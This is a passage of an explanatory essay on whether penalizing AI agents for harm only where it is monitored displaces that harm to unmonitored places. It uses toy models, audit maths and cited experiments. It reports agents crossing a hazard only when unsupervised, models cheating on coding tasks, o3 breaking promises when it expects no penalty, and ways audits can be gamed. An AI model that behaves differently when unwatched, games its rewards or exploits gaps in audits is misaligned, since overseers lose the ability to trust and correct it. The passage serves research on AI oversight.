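The agent has to keep only the recorded cost within the budget. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, similarly warns that meeting an internal cost limit doesn't prove that the designers specified every relevant harm.

### Three routes through a building

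Suppose the robot has a budget of zero and three ways to deliver a parcel. Route A is a shortcut through a busy corridor with sensors. Route B is a slightly slower shortcut through a narrow corridor without sensors, where passing close to people is more dangerous. Route C is longer than both but avoids people.

| Route | Reward | True harm | Recorded cost with partial coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
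| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Without a cost function, the robot takes A and does 1 unit of harm. If the cost function covers both corridors, only C is within the budget, and harm falls to zero. If the function covers only the corridor with sensors, the robot takes B and harm rises to 1.5. Designers who looked only at the recorded cost would see it fall from 1 to 0.

As the designers cut the budget from 1 to 0, the true harm rises steadily from 1 to 1.5. With a budget of 0.5, for example, the robot can take A on half its trips and B on the other half, for an average harm of 1.25.

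A larger penalty doesn't help either. If the robot loses P points for each unit of recorded harm, A is worth 10 − P and B is still worth 9. The robot switches to B when P passes 1, and raising P further changes nothing, as in the stay-move-stop model. If the penalty applied in both corridors, B would be worth 9 − 1.5P, which is always less than A's 10 − P. The robot would then stay with A until P passed 5 and switch directly to C.

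*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an even simpler example, in which an agent chooses between a safe and a harmful action using a learned model of the harm each causes. The model's data did not include the harmful event, so it predicts zero harm for both actions. Real-world feedback keeps showing violations, and each one increases the weight on predicted harm. But that weight multiplies zero, so the agent never changes its behaviour.

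### When total harm rises

Suppose an agent with no cost function would choose a covered harmful option, A. With a budget of zero, a partial penalty moves the harm if the best uncovered harmful option, B, brings more reward than the best harmless one, C. It increases total harm if both of these are true:

reward of B > reward of C

harm of B > harm of A

If B did only 0.4 units of harm, the robot would still move to it, but total harm would fall from 1 to 0.4.

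An option like B may exist for only some tasks. If the robot moves to B on a share s of its trips and takes C on the rest, total harm rises when s times the harm of B is greater than the harm of A. If B's harm is 1.5 and A's is 1, total harm rises when B is available on more than two-thirds of trips.

High coverage therefore does not guarantee low harm. Suppose a building has 20 corridors with equally quick shortcuts, and the robot can use any of them on any trip. Covering 19 of them gives 95% coverage but may prevent no harm, because the robot can always use the uncovered one. For an optimizing agent, the whole improvement could come from covering that remaining corridor, whereas the Dutch immobiliser estimates implied that total car theft would fall gradually as more cars got the device.

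### Random audits

Designers who can't monitor every state can check states at random. Suppose they check each state with a known probability q, independently of what the agent does, and the agent can't see a check coming. If they divide any harm they find by q before recording it, the average comes out right:

expected recorded cost = q × (harm ÷ q) + (1 − q) × 0 = harm

When q is 10%, route B has a one-in-ten chance of a recorded cost of 15, or 1.5 on average. Every route's average recorded cost is the same as under full coverage, so the robot faces the same problem and takes C. The probability can vary between states as long as it is never zero and the designers divide each cost by the probability for the state where it occurs. With a budget of zero, they don't need to divide, because any chance of a recorded cost puts a route over budget.

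Police officers whose locations were secret deterred speeding on every mile in Lazear's model for the same reason. The argument fails if the agent can predict the checks, because it can then limit its harm to times when nobody is checking. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a system for managing AI agents, says predictable audits are equivalent to no audit for an agent that games them.

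It also fails if the designers are wrong about q. Suppose they think they check every corridor 10% of the time but actually check B only 2% of the time, perhaps because the robot can block the camera there. B's expected recorded cost is then 0.3 instead of 1.5. With a penalty of 6 per unit, A is worth 4, C 5 and B 7.2, so the robot takes B.

An optimizing agent will find such weak spots. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) model applicants who may lie about their circumstances to get a larger payment. A lie is worth the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty, and they prove that everyone who lies picks a category where this value is highest. Suppose three categories pay 4, 8 and 12, the penalty is 20, and the audit rates are 10%, 30% and 50%. Every lie is worth 2, which is less than the lowest honest payment of 4, so nobody lies. If the audit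 rate for the top category drops to 30%, falsely claiming it is worth 6, and everyone entitled to 4 will claim 12.

The auditors may also respond to incentives. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a "solver" can gain by giving a persuasive wrong answer, and an "auditor" earns a reward for catching one but pays for each audit and each false alarm. When neither can do better by changing its behaviour, the rates are:

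audit rate = solver's gain from misbehaving ÷ penalty

rate of good behaviour = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses another 2 for a false alarm, the solver behaves well 75% of the time. Doubling the solver's penalty gives the auditor less reason to check, so the number of audits halves and the solver still behaves well 75% of the time. This balance isn't stable, so trained models might not settle there. Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards during training instead of fixing them in advance.

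Even when q is known and the checks are unpredictable, dividing each penalty by q leaves the agent with rare, large penalties. For a harm of 1.5, the recorded penalty has a standard deviation of 4.5 if q is 10% and about 15 if q is 1%. This variation doesn't matter to an agent that knows the average penalty, but a trained agent has to learn from samples.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models with the same expected fine but different audit rates. When they audited 2% of responses, a few heavily fined ones dominated the training updates. Judges preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's 67.2% of the time, barely more than the 66.6% without audits. That preference rate rose by about 4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the audit rate.

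### Harms that two readings can measure

For some harms, as with average-speed cameras, designers don't need to monitor what happens between the start and the end. Two readings are enough for any cost that equals the change in some quantity:

total cost = reading at the end − reading at the start

Fuel use and spending are examples, as long as the agent can't refill the tank or top up the account before the second reading. Time is especially suitable because nobody can replenish it.

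A near miss in a corridor leaves no trace in the robot's final state, so readings taken only at the start and end can't detect it. They also can't show when a harm peaked, just as a driver can go dangerously fast on one stretch and still average a legal speed. Designers can combine checks at every step with a check at the end. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this with a cost function that penalizes hiding dirt at any step but checks for undelivered dirt only at the last step.

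In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom recall a related result about pay that they had proved earlier. If a worker's results build up steadily with some random variation, an efficient contract can base pay on the final total alone. Paying on the total is enough only if the employer doesn't care how the worker reached it.

### Objectives that leave something out

Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. If schools pay teachers by test scores, teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, rewarding one task draws effort away from any other task that competes for the same time.

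Sometimes it is best to offer no bonus. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful the work is, and careless work is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that any bonus for punctuality would make the builder stop putting effort into care, so the homeowner should pay a fixed wage. A fixed wage works only because the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus.

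*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the lesson to AI. Designers can fairly easily reward a self-driving car for a quick trip without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is hard. A stronger reward for quick trips might lead the car to make room less often.

The model also allows the opposite result. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, a bonus for basic skills can improve both. Similarly, a robot that learns to detect people in corridors that have sensors may also get better at avoiding them elsewhere.

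Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about an agent whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people value. In their model, people always prefer more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another.

They prove that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could get a higher score by reducing an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that its objective includes.

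People's overall utility eventually falls below any given level if two further conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. If none of them can fall below zero, the system ends up here:

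| Attributes in the objective | Level of each included attribute | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Revenue, engagement quality and diversity | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5 | 20 |

If the site began with 3 each for revenue and engagement quality and 6 each for diversity and well-being, every incomplete objective would eventually bring the total below its starting value of 18. But each attribute added to the objective improves the result over the row above, so partial coverage is better than none in this example.

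The theorem therefore shows that an agent neglects what its objective omits, which isn't the same as displacement. In the table, the omitted attributes were already at zero, so adding another attribute to the objective couldn't push them lower. The robot, by contrast, takes only one route per trip, so penalizing route A moves it to route B, which it wasn't using before. If it used both corridors on every trip and already passed too close to people in each, a penalty in one of them would reduce total harm.

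The theorem also assumes that restraint uses up resources. If the robot loses no time by keeping its distance from people, it gains nothing by passing close to them where there are no sensors.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest requiring the agent to leave attributes missing from its objective unchanged, or having people update the objective often enough to correct problems early. In their model, combining the two leads to the best possible outcome. However, it's hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed, and updates work only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

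Checks may also cover a smaller share of possible failures as agents get more tools. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) assume that each tool, and some pairs of tools, can fail in a way that needs its own check. If a fifth of pairs can fail, 10 tools need 19 checks and 100 tools need 1,090. Designers who can build only one check per tool would cover 53% of possible failures with 10 tools but 9% with 100. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because one measure can sometimes cover many kinds of behaviour, as elapsed time does for speeding.

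In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents whose reward depends only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed objective produces a catastrophe unless its designers provide an impractical amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and an agent with the right limits on its capability can be useful. Similarly, a more capable robot would be more likely to find route B.

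### How an agent differs from a person

People's motives for harm often fade, but an agent's reward is normally the same on every task, so this difference makes displacement more likely for agents. However, an optimizing agent acts only to increase its reward, so a robot rewarded only for deliveries gains nothing by taking another shortcut once the parcel has arrived.

Moving is often easy for software. Drug sellers in Jersey City risked violence if they worked on someone else's corner, while an agent that switches to an unmonitored tool may lose only a fraction of a second. Designers can make the switch harder or block it. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly concluded that employers should restrict employees' outside activities most when the employees' main work is hard to measure.

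Agents can also make far more attempts than people. Each of Wang and colleagues' training runs had 600 updates of 512 responses, or about 307,000 responses. An agent that tried an unusual option once in 10,000 attempts would try it about 31 times in such a run. A driver who tried one at the same rate would have about a 3% chance of doing so at least once in 300 trips. However, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, training changes a model gradually, so training could end before the agent has fully switched.

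Drivers in Rajasthan had to work out from a few trips where the police might be. An agent in training gets much better information, because penalties occur only in covered states. But if it can't tell covered states from uncovered ones, uncertainty can still restrain it. If the penalty is 6 per unit of harm and the cost function covers B with probability q, route B is worth 9 − 9q. The robot prefers C if it estimates that q is above 44%.

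*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* explores creating this uncertainty by hiding from an AI whether a task is real or a test. A misaligned AI may then behave as its designers want, or reveal its misalignment during a test.

Habits and norms stop many people from doing harm even when they could get away with it. An optimizing agent has neither, but training might give an agent something similar. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent's behaviour depends partly on what its designers measure and partly, with weight 1 − λ, on what they care about. The second part is the agent's only reason to avoid a harm that the measurements don't cover.

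Suppose the designers consider one unit of harm as bad as losing 10 points of reward. Route B is then worth 9 − 15(1 − λ) to the robot, which prefers C if 1 − λ is above about 27%. A fairly weak norm would prevent displacement here, though a more rewarding shortcut would require a stronger norm. The model doesn't cover how an agent would acquire the norm.

### Near-complete displacement or wider restraint

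With enough attempts, accurate feedback and a good uncovered substitute, an optimizing agent would move to B on every task where B yields more reward than C. That would be far more displacement than any of the crime studies established.

The case for wider restraint is based on how trained agents store what they learn. A simple program could keep a separate record for each corridor, so that a penalty in one had no effect on its behaviour in another. A neural network uses many of the same parameters everywhere. Suppose the robot's tendency to pass close to people is:

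tendency = u + v × sensor

The sensor term is 1 in corridors with sensors and 0 elsewhere. After a penalty in a corridor with sensors, a training step lowers both u and v, say by 0.1 each. The tendency then falls by 0.2 in corridors with sensors and by half as much, 0.1, in the others, even though they carry no penalty.

This may not last if the robot also trains in corridors without sensors. Passing close to people there still saves time and brings no penalty, which pushes u back up. Penalties in the corridors with sensors push v further down, until the robot is careful only in those corridors. Restraint is more likely to spread if the corridors without sensors are missing from training or if the robot can't tell the two kinds apart. Only experiments on trained systems can show how often restraint spreads.

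What the agent learns in an uncovered state also depends on the feedback it receives there. A recorded cost of zero teaches it that the act is harmless, while a missing value leaves it uncertain. In the framework of *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent sometimes sees "unobservable" instead of a number, but the hidden reward still counts towards its objective. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) examines how agents can generalize from the rewards they observe. If the robot treated costs in the same way, it might infer from corridor A that passing close to people in corridor B is harmful too.

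*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a minimax standard for rewards that an agent can never observe, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. If the harm on route B could be anything from 0 to 2, a robot following this rule would assume it was 2 and take C. It would also avoid a harmless route that had no sensors. If that route had a reward of 8, the robot would lose 3 points on every trip by avoiding it.

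## What trained AI systems do outside the penalized cases

The delivery robot is hypothetical, but researchers have trained real agents with penalties that apply only in some cases. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes a set of small test worlds for AI agents. In one, called "absent supervisor", the agent moves one cell at a time towards a goal. It gets 50 points for arriving and loses 1 point per step, which favors the shortest path. That path crosses a hazardous tile, and the agent loses another 30 points for crossing it, but only if a supervisor is present.

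Each episode has a 50% chance of including a supervisor, and the agent can see whether one is present. Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to avoid the tile either way, so they kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts 30 points for every crossing. They compare the task to the case of diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), the shortcut is worth 47 points before any penalty, and a nine-step detour is worth 41. These values give the following averages for three ways of behaving.

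| Behaviour | Average reward the agent sees | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Always take the detour | 41 | 41 |
| Take the detour only when supervised | 44 | 29 |

Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, A2C, which learns from its current behaviour, and Rainbow, which can also learn from past attempts. They trained each for a million steps in 20 separate runs and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away.

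### Harm that persists and harm that moves

The penalty here prevents harm without moving it elsewhere, though the result is easy to mistake for displacement. If the tile never carried a penalty, the best policy would cross it in every episode. With a penalty in half the episodes, the best policy crosses it only in the other half, so the penalty prevents half the harm. The agent can't arrange to be unsupervised, and it was already free to cross the tile in unsupervised episodes. The agent is like a driver who slows down for a camera and then returns to the old speed.

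Displacement would be possible if the grid were changed slightly to include a second shortcut, five steps long, across another hazardous tile that never carried a penalty. This shortcut would be worth 45 points, more than the detour, so an optimizing agent would switch to it in supervised episodes, just as the robot switched to route B.

One of the remedies Leike and colleagues suggest for the original task is to inspect at random, as in the audits of the delivery robot. If the agent couldn't see whether the supervisor was present, the detour would be the better choice whenever the chance of supervision was above 20%.

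Another idea is to penalize the agent for letting its behaviour depend on the supervisor. Researchers can measure this dependence in bits. An agent that always takes the same path scores 0 bits, while one that takes the detour only when supervised scores 1, because its path reveals whether the supervisor is there. A penalty of more than 3 points per bit would reduce the selective agent's average from 44 to below 41, making the detour the best choice in every episode. This works only because the supervisor already penalizes crossings half the time. Without the penalty for crossing, an agent could always take the shortcut and still score 0 bits.

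Leike and colleagues also cite Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied reward functions that are wrong in only a small share of states. In that setting, an agent can do much better by choosing at random among good-enough options than by always choosing the highest-scoring one. If 100 routes were good enough for the delivery robot and the highest-scoring one was harmful but not penalized, an optimizing robot would take that route on every trip, while a robot that chose at random among the 100 would take it on 1% of trips.

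### Language models in the same grid

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version of the grid to four language models that had not been trained on the task. All four preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present.

The models' scores show how often they crossed the tile. Each unsupervised crossing makes the hidden score 30 points lower than the visible one. Half the episodes should be unsupervised, so one crossing in each of those would produce an average gap of 15. The gaps ranged from 13.5 to 17.1.

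This is a baseline rather than a response to a penalty, since nobody had trained these models to avoid the tile. The prompts also didn't mention the goal, the rewards or safety, so a model had little reason to think the tile was harmful.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. They used GRPO, which runs several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. In the smallest models, the hidden score stayed near zero while the visible one rose. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25.

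They attribute the results to a failure of exploration, in which the models settle on the shortcut before they find the detour. That may be true of the smaller models, but it fits the largest one less well. If the path lengths above apply, a model that always took the shortcut would average only 32 visible points. The largest model's score of 40 suggests that it took the detour in about two-thirds of supervised episodes while still taking the shortcut in nearly all unsupervised ones. It was apparently moving toward the selective behaviour that A2C and Rainbow had learned. Çağatan and Zhao ended this run before the model had finished learning, so the figures are approximate.

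Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it, and a longer record of the model's own moves didn't help either. The grid still had only one hazardous tile, so none of this is evidence of displacement. Restraint also didn't spread to the unsupervised episodes.

### A possible case of diffusion

Gallego's experiment, which used the same task, hints that restraint can spread. Gallego left the model's parameters unchanged and had it write instructions for itself after every three episodes, then follow them in the next three. Each run had three such rounds.

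In the main condition, the model also received a warning whenever it crossed the tile unsupervised, so every crossing led to some kind of negative feedback. Google's Gemini 3 Flash learned to take the detour in all three runs, for a hidden score of 41. Gallego reports the same score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the text, but a median of 25 in the results table.

In the comparison condition, which is more relevant to partial coverage, the model learned from the visible reward alone, so it lost points for crossing the tile only when supervised. Gemini still finished with a hidden score of 41 in at least two of the three runs, compared with 17 when it had fixed instructions and no chance to learn. This resembles diffusion, because Gemini had apparently learned to avoid the tile in unsupervised episodes too. The other explanation, that all the final episodes in those runs happened to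 be supervised, is unlikely.

Claude's hidden score in the same condition was 17 in every run, the score for crossing the tile every time, even under supervision. So the same partial penalty seems to have produced broad restraint in one model and none in the other.

Three runs per model are far too few to establish a difference between the models. But restraint could plausibly spread here and not in Çağatan and Zhao's experiment. After a handful of episodes, Gemini may have learned that the tile carried a penalty, but not that the penalty disappeared when the supervisor was away. Models trained for much longer have time to learn the exception. This would fit the theoretical prediction that restraint fades if the agent keeps training in cases without a penalty.

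Extending the warnings to unsupervised episodes also has a drawback if the warnings are unreliable. When Gallego added false alarms to at least 20% of harmless steps, Claude's hidden score on this task dropped from 41 to 17.

### Costs learned from incomplete information

A direct test would penalize harm in one part of an environment but not another, and count the harm in both. It would also need a run with no penalties, to show whether harm in the unpenalized part had risen or had been there all along. Such experiments are hard to find. Recent research on missing penalties in safe reinforcement learning is mostly about how an agent can learn a cost function that its designers couldn't fully write down.

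*TraCeS* (2025) uses labels that mark only whether a whole attempt was acceptable. A program estimates how much each step contributed to a violation. It gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and the product of these numbers is the estimated chance that the attempt is still free of violations. If three steps have values of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.99, that chance is about 49%, and the second step accounts for most of the estimated risk. The agent can then train on these step-by-step estimates.

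In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), the agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded data that contains no unsafe examples. A written description of the safety rule makes up for the missing examples. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be records only of trips on which it kept its distance, plus the instruction "don't pass close to people".

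Both methods are meant to extend a penalty to cases where nobody recorded one. If they worked on the robot, they might close the gap in coverage at route B. But neither setup tests displacement, because neither compares a region where harm is penalized with one where it is deliberately left unpenalized.

### Safety training in one setting and behaviour in another

Large language models offer a different kind of test because developers can't train them on every situation they will meet. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained them to. Safety training with chat-style prompts made the models behave well in chat, but misaligned behaviour persisted on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of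 actions.

The benefit of the safety training did not fully spread to agentic tasks, where misbehaviour persisted. That persistence is not displacement, which would require misbehaviour on those tasks to rise above its level before the safety training. Harm did spread, in a pattern that resembles diffusion of benefits in reverse, when rewards for one kind of cheating led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

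In a more encouraging result, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train beneficial traits, and alignment improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training didn't cover. This resembles diffusion, although the training rewarded good behaviour instead of only penalizing harm.

The two results are compatible. The Anthropic models had already earned rewards for cheating on coding tasks, so safety training on chat had to overcome that habit. Chat and agentic tasks also look very different, which makes it easy for a model to learn separate habits. In the OpenAI study, the new domains may not have given the models any competing reward.

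Displacement can also happen when AI systems are trained. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways that go undetected.

### What a model expects its grader to reward

Whether a model's restraint extends to unpenalized cases may depend on the reason for it. A model could keep a promise because it has learned to be honest or because it predicts that honesty will score higher, and its behavior during training can look the same either way.

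To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, so they gave the models no example to imitate.

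Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that had no safety training. They gave both versions a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
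| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the late version, the odds of a broken promise were nearly 70 times as high with the first belief as with the second. In the early version, they were about twice as high.

Højmark and colleagues also measured choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the o3 run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the models' choices changed comparatively little. As a basic check, the researchers trained models to please one particular party, and the method correctly identified that party.

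The result shows neither displacement nor diffusion. The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so believing that broken promises would go unpunished didn't make it break more of them. It broke far fewer when it believed they would be punished. The experiment also had no second task where the model could have been dishonest instead.

However, it does suggest that diffusion would be fragile in such a model. If the model's honesty depends on its expected score, the score gives it no incentive to stay honest where it predicts no penalty. It might still be honest there if it wrongly predicts a penalty, just as a driver might slow down where they wrongly expect a speed camera.

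It's unclear how common this effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 versions were also unusual because they had no safety training. Both sets of documents may also have made honesty more salient to the model; in the early version, both reduced broken promises well below the original rate.

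### Which strategies training favours

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to track how traits spread during reinforcement learning. Under this equation, a trait becomes more common if attempts with it tend to earn more reward. In a toy experiment, each possible action had a quality that determined its reward and a trait that was correlated with that quality but did not itself affect reward. Traits positively correlated with reward became more common, and negatively correlated ones became rarer.

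This explains why restraint can spread at first and then shrink when only some cases are penalized. Suppose an agent loses 4 points per task by being careful, and half its tasks carry a 12-point penalty for carelessness. An agent that is always careful scores 8 points more than an always careless one on the penalized tasks and 4 points less on the others, for an average gain of 2. An agent that is careful only on the penalized tasks gains 4 on average. Training therefore favours both kinds of care over carelessness, and selective care most.

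If every task in training carries the penalty, both kinds of care gain 8 points, so training doesn't favor either one. The agent may then be careful or careless in new situations, depending on which habit it happened to learn.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training tasks make an AI model more likely to seek reward, meaning that it reasons about what will earn reward. In the paper's toy model, sufficiently diverse training could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

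Suppose training includes 20 kinds of task, each with a different rule. A habit that suits only one kind helps in a twentieth of the training, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of it, so training reinforces that strategy far more often. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during training, which could help researchers test arguments like this one.

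The diversity hypothesis doesn't predict displacement or diffusion on its own, because honesty can also work across many environments. If every grader penalizes dishonesty, an honest model and a reward-seeking one do equally well, and varied training could strengthen either. The reward-seeking model gains an advantage only when dishonesty earns more reward on some training tasks. Adding more kinds of task that leave the same dishonesty unpenalized would therefore strengthen selective restraint, while penalizing that dishonesty would remove the reward-seeking model's advantage.
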